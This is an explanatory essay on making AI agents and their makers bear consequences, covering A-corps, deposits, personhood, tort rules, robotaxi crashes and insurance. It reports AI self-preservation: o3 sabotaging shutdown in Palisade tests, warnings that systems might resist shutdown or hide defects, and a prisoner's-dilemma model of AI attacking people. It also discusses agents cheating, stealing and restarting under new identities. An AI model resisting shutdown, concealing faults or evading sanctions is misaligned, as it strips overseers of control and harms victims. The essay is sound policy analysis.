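One proposed solution is a new kind of company called an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which people would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, make contracts, and sue or be sued, and its owners would have to disclose who they are. An AI manager would hold a secret digital key, and an action would legally count as the A-corp's only if it carried a signature made with that key or with a limited pass issued under it. One copy of the AI might have a pass to inspect network settings without changing them, while another might have a pass to spend up to $100. A bank could check a signature against a public registry in a fraction of a second. After an accident, investigators could trace the signatures back to the A-corp and its owners.

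Arbel and colleagues expect thick identity to emerge without anyone having to work out which programs share a goal. The A-corp is liable for everything done with its key, so a manager that shares the key with an agent pursuing different goals could lose all the A-corp's money. Careless managers would eventually be unable to pay for their computing power, and the surviving A-corps would act more and more like single agents with steady goals. They base this prediction on how ordinary firms compete, and nobody has tested it with A-corps. Some of the failures along the way could also leave victims unpaid.

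Voluntary registration would miss many of the worst cases. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never chose to deal with its operator, and a money launderer would rather not know who is on the other side of a deal. Arbel and colleagues therefore want the law eventually to require AI agents to register before they act in public and businesses to check the agents' credentials. Some legislatures are moving in the opposite direction, with Idaho and Utah passing laws against granting legal personhood to AI.

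### What a sanction needs in order to deter

A sanction can deter an AI agent only if the agent keeps the same identity until the penalty arrives and the penalty hinders a goal that guides its choices. Someone must also be likely to detect the misconduct, and the agent must not be able to start again easily as a new copy. A human pilot meets most of these conditions without any special arrangement.

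| Condition | Human pilot | AI agent today | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting identity | One body and one legal name | Copies that may exist for minutes | Digital keys and a public registry |
| A goal the penalty hinders | Staying alive, free and employed | Usually just the current task | Money or computing power that the task requires |
| Detection | Colleagues, inspectors and flight recorders | Logs, if anyone keeps and reads them | A signed record of each action |
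| No cheap fresh start | Her record follows her | A new copy costs very little | A fee or deposit for each new identity |

The goal is probably the hardest of these to supply. DeBardeleben points out that most AI systems in use have no lasting preferences about their own future. A language model often keeps nothing between requests unless developers add a memory. A fine due next month can't hinder the goal of an agent that will finish its task and stop running this afternoon.

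### Ships, trading funds and registrations

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can assign separately. On this view, a court could penalise an AI system even if it had no right to vote and nobody believed it was conscious. Maritime law already treats ships similarly. If a ship causes damage and its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies, a court can arrest the ship and sell it to pay the claim.

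Leibo and colleagues also draw on the *peculium* of Roman law, a fund that a slave owner set aside for a slave to do business with. The owner was liable for that business only up to the value of the fund. A modern version would require an AI agent to have registered capital or insurance. The agent might also need a registration certificate to operate in the economy, and a court could seize that certificate. Other agents would have to refuse to deal with an agent that had lost its certificate, or risk sanctions themselves.

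The comparison with ships supports compensation better than it supports deterrence. Selling a ship pays the victim and may make its owner more careful, but it can't deter the ship itself. Compensation alone may justify giving an agent something to lose when it has no owner to sue. Leibo and colleagues describe an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then harms someone, its money may be all that the victim can claim.

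### How large would a deposit have to be?

A deposit is simpler and does not need a new kind of legal person. Someone sets money aside before the agent starts work and loses some or all of it if the agent causes harm. In *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (2026), the terms for each action state in advance what the agent may touch, how to undo any damage, and which remaining losses the deposit covers. The scheme covers only harms that money can repair and whose size has a known limit. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that agents could deposit computing time instead of money, but leaves the detailed design for later.

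Suppose an agent that pays a company's bills could gain $1,000 towards its own goal by cheating a supplier. If G is the gain, q the chance of detection and f the share of the deposit it forfeits when caught, cheating stops paying once the deposit D is larger than

G / (q × f)

Under the table's assumptions, an agent caught cheating keeps the $1,000 but loses the whole deposit, so f is 1. The last column shows the cost of tying up the deposit if the money could have earned 10% a year elsewhere.

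| Chance of detection | Deposit needed | Cost of tying it up for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1,000 | $100 |
| 50% | $2,000 | $200 |
| 10% | $10,000 | $1,000 |
| 1% | $100,000 | $10,000 |

If the chance of detection is 10%, tying up the deposit for a year costs as much as the theft it is meant to prevent. Doubling the chance of detection halves the required deposit, so more monitoring may be cheaper than a larger deposit.

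*AgentCity* (2026), a proposed system of rules for markets in which AI agents do the work, uses the same formula. For a risky task with $100,000 at stake, the formula gives a deposit of about $376,000. This implies that a cheating agent, which might escape detection, would lose only about 27% of its deposit on average. Because nobody knows the exact chance of detection, *AgentCity* recommends tripling the minimum deposit, to about $1.1 million. An honest agent gets the money back, but tying up $324,000 costs about $89 a day. That is affordable for a task that takes a few hours but expensive for a permanent job.

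A shared deposit deters cheating much less when an agent has many copies. If 100 copies of the bill-paying agent share a $10,000 deposit and each gains $1,000 by cheating once, together they gain $100,000 and lose at most $10,000, even if all of them are caught. The deposit therefore has to grow with the total amount of money the copies control.

Carelessness requires a separate calculation, because the agent's gain is the cost of the care it skips. In the worked example of care and accidents, an operator chose the highest level of care only if she had more than about $6,667 to lose. If investigators could trace only half of all accidents to the agent responsible, the agent would need more than $13,333 at stake, which is more than the $10,000 of harm the accident would do.

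### Starting again under a new name

An agent that loses its registration or reputation might copy itself and carry on under a new identity. Leibo and colleagues compare this to a "phoenix company", which closes to escape its debts and reopens under another name. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) presents an economic model of when this is profitable. In each period, an agent can earn a fee for honest work, or take what customers have entrusted to it and continue with a damaged reputation or a new identity.

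Suppose customers entrust the agent with $10,000. Honest work earns a 5% fee, or $500. The agent could instead steal 80% of the money and spend $500 on a new identity, which leaves it with $7,500. If tying up a deposit costs 2% of its value, a deposit of about $7,143 makes the two choices equally profitable in that period, at about $357 each, leaving aside the cost of doing the work well.

An agent that expects future business needs a smaller deposit, because stealing would also lose it the fees that its reputation would have earned. This effect is weaker if the agent can quickly win customers under a new identity. A good reputation also attracts more money, so it increases what the agent could steal as well as what it could lose. Gatta and colleagues assume that a thief always forfeits its deposit. If some thefts went undetected, the deposit would have to be larger.

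Arbel and colleagues expect the cost of registering and funding a new A-corp to discourage fresh starts. Leibo and colleagues suggest recording which agent created which, and putting new agents on probation if their operator has been sanctioned.

Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, takes nearly the opposite approach. Agents would create their own identities, without anyone's permission, on a blockchain, a shared public ledger that no single authority controls. They could then pledge their reputations as security for their debts. But an agent that can easily abandon its identity loses little when it defaults. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) also warns that digital currencies create dangers that ordinary money does not, including some from anonymity. Arbel and colleagues similarly advise against building A-corps on blockchains, because their scheme depends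 on identifying the owners.

### Rights that an AI system could lose

Salib and Goldstein (2026), two of the three people who proposed A-corps, also consider future AI systems that match or exceed people at most work. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, they expect the owner of such a system to switch it off or retrain it if its goals do not match the owner's. A system that expects to be switched off has little reason to fear any further penalty. It also has a reason to resist, which gives people a stronger reason to act against it first. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, although both would be better off at peace.

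One proposal would give AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for injuries, as companies can. People might then supply an AI system with computing power in exchange for a cancer treatment. Each trade would benefit both sides, and the prospect of further trades would give each side something to lose by attacking the other.

Suppose a year of trade is worth 1 to the AI system, while attacking is worth 10 but ends trade for good. If the system expects a 95% chance each year that trade will continue, trade is worth a total of 1/(1 − 0.95), or 20, and trading is the better choice. If that chance is 85%, trade is worth about 6.7, and attacking is better. The result depends on how likely the system thinks people are to keep trading and how much it could take by force, and nobody knows either number.

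Salib and Goldstein do not think a right against being switched off would be enough. People could not credibly promise to honour it as AI systems became more powerful, and it would benefit AI systems only at people's expense. They also accept that serious conflict could occur even if AI systems could own property and make contracts. Their argument relies on people still having something worth trading, and they expect that to remain true for longer than many others do. The argument hardly applies to a program that lands a delivery drone and keeps no plans for the next flight.

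### Would it hide its faults or resist being switched off?

An AI system with something to lose would have a reason to protect it. DeBardeleben warns that such a system might resist shutdown or conceal defects to keep its authority. Sanctions would help only if people could impose them reliably without giving the system new reasons to evade control. The Germanwings co-pilot, who hid his illness, shows how difficult this is even with human operators.

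Arbel and colleagues reply that AI systems may resist shutdown even when they own nothing, because a system cannot finish a task after someone switches it off. They cite tests by Palisade Research in which o3, an older OpenAI model, sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted did so more often when told in their instructions that the machine held their only copy and that they would never run again.

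Under their scheme, an A-corp's money and contracts would survive when someone switched off one of its copies, so the copy might have less reason to resist. They admit that this would not work for a copy whose goal is its own survival. The scheme also wouldn't help when an authority needs to close the whole A-corp or withdraw a faulty model on which every copy runs, as a dangerous flaw would probably require.

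Property could also help control a system that behaves well only until it is powerful enough to misbehave. Arbel and colleagues argue that registered property is easier to watch and confiscate than hidden property, and that other A-corps would have an interest in stopping a rogue A-corp. Confiscation would still have to happen before the system became powerful enough to prevent it.

An agent could have less reason to hide its mistakes if the penalty were lower for those it reports itself, as in the FAA's confidential scheme for air traffic controllers. Suppose an agent would lose a $10,000 deposit if someone discovered its mistake, and the chance of discovery is 10%. Hiding the mistake costs it $1,000 on average, so it does better to report if the penalty for reporting is below $1,000. A penalty just under that amount barely weakens its reason to avoid mistakes, because a hidden mistake would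 have cost about the same on average. But if the agent can hide mistakes well enough to cut the chance of discovery to 1%, the penalty for reporting has to fall below $100, and the deposit then gives it very little reason to be careful.

### Who would bear the loss?

A deposit directly deters only whoever loses the money. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), the deposit comes from the company that provides the agent. This gives the company a reason to test and restrict the agent, and may reassure customers that the company expects few claims. But the agent loses nothing unless the forfeited money makes its task harder.

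The company could train or instruct its agent to try to avoid forfeiting a deposit. But it could also teach the agent to try to avoid harming other people, without putting up any money. The deposit would then mainly give the company a financial reason to do that training properly.

A-corps have a similar problem, because their human owners could take the money out as dividends and close them down. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that owners might pay AI systems a kind of salary by letting them spend some of the money on their own goals. That would give an AI agent a stake separate from its owner's, but only if the agent had private goals, which developers usually try to prevent.

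Legal personhood might also protect the companies behind an AI system from liability. In 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making advanced robots "electronic persons" responsible for repairing the damage they cause. A company could have a dangerous system made an electronic person, give it little money and keep the profits elsewhere. If an A-corp with $50,000 caused $1 million of harm, its victims would be $950,000 short unless they could also recover from its owners. The owners would have less reason to prevent the accident than if all their assets were at risk.

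Arbel and colleagues nevertheless favour limited liability as the starting point, partly because it would encourage owners to register their agents. Courts could still hold owners liable if they gave an A-corp too little money, mixed its money with their own or ordered the wrongdoing. If that proved too weak, a legislature could make owners liable without limit, though this would make the A-corp's own money less important to victims, except where nobody could find an owner able to pay.

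## Can the companies behind the system carry the consequences instead?

When an AI system with no money of its own causes harm, the victim will usually seek compensation from the company that built or deployed it. A company can lose money, customers and its permission to operate. The threat of those losses makes the system safer only if managers act on it before harm occurs.

### Six ways to reach a company

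| Tool | When the company pays | What it can lose | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | A victim proves that it took too little care | Damages | The proof may lie inside the company |
| Strict liability | Its system causes harm, however careful it was | Damages | It cannot pay more than it owns |
| Compulsory insurance | Before any accident, through the premium | Premiums, or the business if nobody will insure it | The insurer has to be able to judge the risk |
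| Fines | It breaks a rule, even if nobody is hurt | A sum that the law usually caps | The cap may be tiny beside its revenue |
| Loss of permission | A regulator finds it unsafe or dishonest | All its income from the activity | Regulators may hesitate to close a useful service |
| Personal liability of managers | A manager commits or consents to an offence | The manager's money, job or liberty | It can be hard to show who knew what |

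Fines and permit restrictions are the easiest penalties to use against a company because they need not depend on anyone's intentions. As Daily Journal's *No box for robot* explains, a regulator can restrict a fleet and police can send a traffic notice to a corporation without finding a guilty mind, but California's more serious homicide charges require that a particular defendant had a particular mental state. Under the state's Assembly Bill 1777, police can cite the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. Alliance for Innovation and Infrastructure's *Robots under arrest* recommends the bill as a model for other states to try.

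The United States has no comprehensive federal law on who pays when a self-driving car crashes, so liability depends on state law and ordinary injury claims, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Self-driving vehicles liability assignment in crashes and violations*. Through Assembly Bill 316, California barred companies from arguing that an AI system's independence absolves them, a defence that an analysis for the state Legislature had warned they might use. A company can still argue that it took reasonable care or that something else caused the harm.

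### Negligence or strict liability?

A victim suing for negligence must prove that the company was careless, but under strict liability she has to show only that its system caused the harm. US courts already apply strict liability to people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers.

The law professor Gabriel Weil wants the same rule for companies that develop the most advanced AI. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argues that negligence law requires only established precautions, and nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI reliably safe. A company that pays for all the harm it causes has a reason to look for better precautions. Weil also observes, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, that when a driver hits someone, a court asks whether he was speeding, texting or drunk, and never whether the trip was worth the danger to other people. Similarly, a developer that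 ran all the standard tests would probably escape liability, even if its engineers knew that its safeguards were weak.

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan defends the negligence standard, mainly because general-purpose AI has so many uses. Suppose a model teaches a beginner to program, and he later uses that skill to break into someone's cryptocurrency wallet. A general rule of strict liability would make the developer pay for the harm. Developers afraid of such claims might withhold useful abilities, and most of the people who lost out would have no way to persuade them otherwise. Weil replies that governments can subsidise valuable kinds of AI directly instead of letting companies leave victims to bear the harm.

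This objection is weaker for software that drives a car or flies a drone. Its developer can foresee most of its uses, and the usual danger is that it malfunctions. For malfunctions, Ramakrishnan himself would move negligence closer to strict liability. If a model behaved in a clearly flawed way, a jury could find the developer negligent without further proof. Under a stronger version of this rule, the developer would have to prove it had been careful.

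*Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) divides responsibility between the developer and the deployer, the person or firm that uses the agent. A cyclist hit by a partly automated car, or a patient whose doctor relied on an AI system to read a scan, may not know that AI is involved and cannot take precautions against it, so making these victims bear the loss would achieve nothing. Herbosch favours strict liability for developers of highly complex systems, and a flexible standard for deployers that becomes more demanding as the developer tells them more about the system's limits. The flexible standard gives developers a reason to disclose those limits.

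### When the harm is more than the company owns

The choice of rule matters differently if an accident could bankrupt the company. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model could do $200 billion of harm. The developer can choose among three safety programmes. The last two columns of the table show each programme's cost plus the expected losses, first for the company under strict liability and then for society, with the lowest total in each column in bold.

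| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Company's total | Society's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4,000 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | **$60 million** | $2,010 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1,050 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | **$400 million** |

Under strict liability, the company chooses the basic programme because it can lose only $5 billion of the $200 billion. A negligence rule can lead it to choose the advanced programme instead. If courts treated that programme as reasonable care, the company would owe nothing after an accident, so the programme would cost it $50 million in total, compared with $60 million for the basic one. Ramakrishnan adds that a company's lawyers could then tell its managers that good testing might save the firm from ruin.

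He concludes that negligence gives the company a significant incentive to adopt either of the stronger programmes, but his own figures contradict this for the comprehensive one. If courts required it, complying would cost the company $200 million, and it would do better to ignore the standard and pay for the basic programme. It would choose the comprehensive programme only if it had more than $30 billion at stake under negligence, or more than $37.5 billion under strict liability. Negligence therefore helps with this version of the judgment-proof problem, but neither rule gets the company to the level of safety that is best for society.

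Weil proposes charging companies for catastrophes their systems could have caused but didn't. He imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial and tricks people into taking part. A hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in all. If the court finds that using such a system also carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm from that risk is $2 billion. Weil would therefore award each participant another $20 million in punitive damages.

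That is 200 times each participant's own loss. US courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Supreme Court has indicated that awards of ten times the ordinary damages or more will rarely be constitutional. Weil thinks that state courts or legislatures could drop the requirement of malice or recklessness. His $2 billion is too low if some dangerous deployments never lead to a lawsuit. If only one in four led to a lawsuit, the award would have to be $8 billion to have the same effect on the company's decision.

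The method depends mainly on how many small failures come before a large one. Weil calculates that punitive damages could cover a harm 1,000 times the maximum insurable amount if there were 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, but only ten times that amount if there were ten. A system that behaved well until it could do enormous damage might produce no near misses.

### Holding a computer to a driver's standard

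The law already has a standard of care for human drivers, which could also apply to self-driving cars. In *Winning the Imitation Game*, Widen and Koopman (2023) propose that state legislatures create a legal category called a "computer driver". If a computer driver negligently injured someone, that person could bring an ordinary negligence claim against the manufacturer.

Suppose a robotaxi runs a red light and hits a cyclist. In a product liability case, she might need experts to study the software and identify a design defect. Under the proposal in Koopman (2023), *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts*, she would only have to show that the car ran the light and that a reasonable driver would have stopped. The comparison is with a reasonable driver, not an average one, so a manufacturer could not excuse running the light by proving that its cars crash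 less often than people do. Product liability would remain for the kinds of case it usually handles.

The proposal also covers cars that pass control back to a person. Koopman and Widen (2023), in *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles*, would set a period after the handover during which a court could not find the person negligent, so she would not be to blame for a crash that happened before she could understand the situation. When a person supervises the computer continuously, Koopman would require an effective system for checking that she is paying attention, and would expect her to intervene when she could reasonably know that she should.

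A human standard may be too lenient for a machine. A car with radar might be able to avoid a pedestrian whom no human driver could have seen in time, but under this standard the manufacturer would owe nothing if the car hit him, because a careful person would have hit him too. Herbosch argues that developers need a reason to keep improving even after their systems outperform people. The standard is also harder to apply outside driving. Courts have judged human drivers for more than a century, but they have little idea what a reasonable person would do if she could take thousands of actions on a computer network over a few days.

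### The safety driver in Tempe

In March 2018, Uber was testing its self-driving software in a Volvo in Tempe, Arizona, when the car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across a dark road. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was there to take over if the software failed.

The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash but kept changing its classification of her, from an unknown object to a vehicle to a bicycle (Wamsley, 2019, *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*). It determined that the car needed to brake hard, but Uber had disabled emergency braking while the computer was in control and had not designed the system to alert the driver. Vasquez was looking down and swerved less than a second before the impact. The authorities said she was streaming a television show on her phone, while her lawyers said she was looking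 at a work messaging program.

A prosecutor decided in 2019 that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber as a corporation. WSIU's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that Vasquez, whom prosecutors had charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. The NTSB had concluded that the main cause of the crash was her failure to watch the road. It also cited Uber's inadequate safety procedures and poor oversight of its drivers, Arizona's weak supervision of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross away from a crosswalk.

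The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed for a failure they had limited control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the human nearest to an accident in a complex automated system can absorb the blame, which protects the technology and its designers.

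One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor. The operators inferred from other readings that there was too much water and shut off the pumps that could have cooled the reactor. Early headlines blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but the plant's managers had ignored a recurring fault with the filters and told workers to cut corners when testing valves.

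Vasquez fits the description only in part. Her whole job was to watch the road, and she could have done it. But other people had disabled the emergency brakes, left the car without an alarm and sent her out alone. In court, her lawyer blamed the lack of a second employee. Watching a machine that nearly always drives correctly is dull, and after an air traffic controller fell asleep, the FAA added a second one. Although Vasquez was in the car, she was in little physical danger, because a pedestrian is unlikely to injure someone inside a heavy SUV. Her main risk was prosecution, and that threat did not keep her eyes on the road.

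Uber faced some consequences. It settled with Herzberg's family and withdrew its self-driving cars from Arizona, where the governor banned it from further testing. In 2020 it transferred its self-driving business to another company, Aurora. But prosecutors charged only the safety driver, who had the least say in how Uber ran its tests.

### How Cruise lost its business

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a company that General Motors controlled. The taxi hit her too, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath it. *Answers to the Democratic Questions for the Record* (Smith, 2026), a letter to US senators, describes how Cruise quickly showed regulators and journalists a video of the first collision but did not show or mention that its car had then dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet.

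Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped driverless service across the country. Its chief executive resigned in November, and the company soon dismissed about a quarter of its staff. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

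| Penalty | Amount |
|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 |
| Federal road safety regulator | $1.5 million |
| Federal criminal fine for a false report | $500,000 |
| **Total** | **About $2.1 million** |

The fines came to about 0.02% of the $10 billion General Motors had spent. A few weeks without permits did more damage to Cruise than all the fines together, though comparing the fines with that spending somewhat overstates the suspension's effect. General Motors had already spent the money, and it gave other reasons for closing the business, including the cost of expanding it and growing competition.

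The loss of a permit is a severe threat to a company whose whole business depends on it, but a large company with many other products would lose a smaller share of its income. A suspension also stops every car in the fleet, including any that would have prevented accidents, and a regulator may find it much harder to order one once a city relies on the service.

Both the crash and the cover-up contributed to Cruise's suspension, so other companies may learn to be more honest or to hide their mistakes better. Smith describes another case of missing evidence, a 2019 crash in which a driver relying on Tesla's driver-assistance system went through a stop sign, killing one person and seriously injuring another. Tesla insisted for years that it did not have key data about the crash, until an outside expert recovered the data from the car. A jury awarded $243 million, including $200 million in punitive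 damages, and a judge upheld the verdict in February 2026. The victims could sue only because they were not Tesla customers, whose contracts require private arbitration.

Ramakrishnan sees the same danger for AI developers generally. If a company's research into its model's risks could help someone sue it, the company has a reason not to do the research or publish it, so liability alone can suppress information that everyone else needs.

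### Britain's answer

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a type of car to drive itself only if a company accepts responsibility for how it drives. This company, called the "authorised self-driving entity", is usually the car's manufacturer or the developer of its software. Its managers can be imprisoned if they conceal dangers. The Act also requires the government to set safety principles with the aim of making these cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

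While the car drives itself, a person in the driver's seat is a "user-in-charge". A court cannot convict her of an offence, such as speeding, that results from how the car drives. She must still keep the car insured and take over when it signals her to and gives her enough time. If a car needs nobody in that role, a licensed company must oversee the journey. The Act calls this company the "operator", although the software makes the moment-to-moment decisions.

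When a self-driving car breaks traffic rules, the regulator can fine the authorised company, order it to make changes, or suspend or withdraw its authorisation. The criminal offences for managers concern information. A company commits an offence if it gives the authorities false safety information or withholds information it should have provided. A senior manager who consented to this or knowingly let it happen also commits an offence. The person the company named as responsible for its disclosures can commit one too, unless she took reasonable precautions. The maximum sentence is two years, or 14 years if the offence is linked to a death or serious injury.

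If such a law had applied in San Francisco, prosecutors could have asked which of Cruise's managers knew about the dragging when the company showed its video. The offences would have been less useful in Tempe, where the main problem was how Uber set up its tests. A British manager who honestly approves a dangerous design does not commit a disclosure offence, although older crimes such as gross negligence manslaughter might still apply. The law also leaves managers some reason not to look for problems, since they cannot knowingly conceal a fault that nobody has found. The regulator's powers to demand data and inspect premises are meant to limit this.

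Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, but most of it depends on regulations. In June 2025, the government said it would allow small commercial services without a safety driver from spring 2026, under a separate permit scheme, and bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, no car has yet been fully authorised, so nobody can tell whether the threat of prison makes managers more honest.

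Personal liability may work less well for general-purpose AI agents. Britain's financial regulators already hold named senior managers responsible for parts of a bank. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, point out that such rules assume a manager can foresee and control the risks. But a bank may buy an agent from a firm that adapted another company's model. The developer knows the model's weaknesses and the bank knows how it will use the agent, but each may not know enough to predict what will go wrong. Reed and colleagues would leave the main responsibility with the bank but extend regulation to the other firms.

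### Fines and revenue

New York's RAISE Act requires developers of the most advanced AI models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A first violation carries a fine of up to $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company the law covers and 0.002% for a developer with $50 billion in revenue.

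If complying with a safety rule costs $5 million and breaking it costs at most $1 million, a company that cares only about the fine will break the rule, even if it is certain to get caught. If the regulator discovers one violation in ten, such a company will break the rule whenever complying costs more than $100,000. The maximum fine rises to $3 million for later violations, which is still less than the $5 million cost of complying in this example. The European Union's AI Act instead allows fines for developers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

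This comparison leaves out the other consequences of a violation. A public finding that a company hid an incident could drive away customers and help victims in court. Ramakrishnan cites research suggesting that companies fear the harm lawsuits do to their reputations more than the damages they would have to pay. Also, the RAISE Act's fines are for failing to plan and report, while people who suffer harm can bring ordinary claims. The fines may be enough to make a developer submit a report on time, but they are far too small to affect whether it releases a dangerous model that would be profitable.

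### What insurers will cover

Insurance can make a company pay for a risk before anyone is hurt. If an AI system has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 million of harm, a fair annual premium is $100,000, excluding the insurer's own costs. A safety measure that halves the risk saves the company $50,000 a year if the insurer can tell that the measure works. Weil would require developers to carry more insurance as their models became capable of greater harm. Under this proposal, a developer that could neither get insurance nor raise enough money to cover the risk itself could not release its model.

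Cars are the easiest case because motor insurance is already compulsory in most places. Under a 2018 British law, the insurer of a self-driving car pays the victim first and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. California requires companies that test or run driverless cars to show they can pay $5 million in damages.

Insurance for other kinds of AI is at an earlier stage, and much of the industry has been trying to avoid the risk. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many US insurers, introduced optional clauses that let insurers exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business cover. Some insurers sell specialised policies instead. Since 2018 Munich Re has covered AI systems that perform worse than promised, and the start-up Armilla began selling similar cover through Lloyd's of London in 2025. Press reports that year put OpenAI's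 own cover for AI risks at up to $300 million, though one source said it was much lower. Even $300 million is a small fraction of the $200 billion catastrophe in Ramakrishnan's example.

Insurers know how often human drivers crash, but they have few years of claims involving AI agents, and each new model may behave differently from the last. One flaw could also produce claims from thousands of customers on the same day. Proposed laws add to the uncertainty. Law360's *2026 State AI Bills That Could Expand Liability Insurance Risk* describes a Michigan bill that would let children and their guardians sue over harmful chatbots. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025), a report on liability and insurance in the United States, predicts that insurance for AI agents will become a growing market as ordinary car insurance declines. It recommends compulsory cover for some uses of AI and larger punitive damages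 for catastrophes that nobody can insure.

### Making every company pay for one company's accident

US nuclear law goes further than ordinary insurance by making reactor owners pay for one another's accidents. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as amended, each nuclear site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident's damage exceeds that, the owners of all the country's roughly 95 large reactors share the excess, up to about $166 million per reactor, in yearly instalments of about $25 million. Together, the insurance and shared payments cover about $16 billion. The owners owe nothing beyond that, and Congress would have to decide who paid the rest.

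If the harm exceeded the insurance by $10 billion, each owner would pay about $105 million for every reactor it had, even if its own reactors had run perfectly. This gives owners a reason to care how their competitors run their plants. After Three Mile Island, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and compares their performance. Fear of stricter regulation and of losing public support probably influenced them too. Insurers paid only about $71 million for Three Mile Island, and the owners have never had to make the shared payments.

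AI developers could face a similar duty as a condition of releasing their most capable models. If five companies of equal size shared a $50 billion loss, each would pay $10 billion, which would give them a much stronger reason to watch one another than reactor owners have. But the company that caused the accident would pay only a fifth of the loss. The law could require that company to pay all it can before the others contribute, so that it still has its own reason to be careful.

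Deciding who belonged in the group would be harder for AI than for nuclear power. A reactor cannot run without a federal licence or move to another country. Anyone can copy a model whose developer has published it, and a foreign developer might refuse to contribute. AI companies also compete more directly than power stations do, so they would be reluctant to let rivals inspect their systems. Close cooperation could break competition law unless Congress allowed it.

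Weil rejects the nuclear law as a model for AI because it limits what the industry can owe. He argues that engineers know how to make reactors safe, so regulators could set strict rules and use the limited fund mainly to compensate victims. With AI, he wants developers or their insurers to bear the risk of the very worst outcomes, because no regulator yet knows which rules would prevent them. He does not object to companies sharing losses, and Congress could require AI companies to do so without limit. But one accident could then bankrupt the careful companies along with the careless one, and investors might refuse to fund any of them.

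## How should an autonomous operator be certified and watched in service?

Fines, lawsuits and insurance premiums work better if someone can tell how dangerous a system is before it hurts many people. A company can measure how often its self-driving cars have minor crashes by driving them and counting, but deaths are so rare that it has to drive hundreds of millions of miles to learn much about them.

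### What test miles can prove

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the US research organisation RAND, worked out how far is far enough. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If a self-driving car has the same death rate, F = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile, the chance that it drives n miles without a death is

(1 − F)ⁿ ≈ e^(−F·n)

To show with 95% confidence that a system is no worse than this, its cars must drive so far without a death that a system with death rate F would manage it only 5% of the time. That happens when F·n equals the natural logarithm of 20, which is almost exactly 3, so

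n = 3 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years.

Even a good system can fail this test of driving 275 million miles without a death. A system exactly as safe as human drivers would average three deaths over that distance and would pass only one time in 20. A system ten times as safe would still fail about a quarter of the time. A death need not end the test, but it raises the required distance to about 435 million miles, and a second death raises it to about 578 million.

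Measuring the death rate takes much more driving than showing that it is below a given limit. Kalra and Paddock calculate that the cars would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles to estimate the rate to within 20%. At the human rate, about 96 deaths would occur over that distance. They conclude that test-driving alone cannot establish safety before release, and recommend new test methods and rules that change as the technology does.

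### The robotaxi record

Companies have since collected many of those miles by carrying passengers. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to its safety data. Its fleet was covering more than 4 million miles a week, so it would have passed 275 million within days.

Waymo's main figures do not settle the question about deaths, because they combine deaths with serious injuries. The answer also depends on which deaths count. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and someone in another car died. The human death rate includes deaths regardless of fault, so a strict count would include this one, and the test would need at least 435 million miles. Counting it against Waymo seems harsh, because its car was stationary.

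The evidence on injuries is much stronger, because they happen more often. The table shows approximate numbers of crashes, worked out from Waymo's percentages.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
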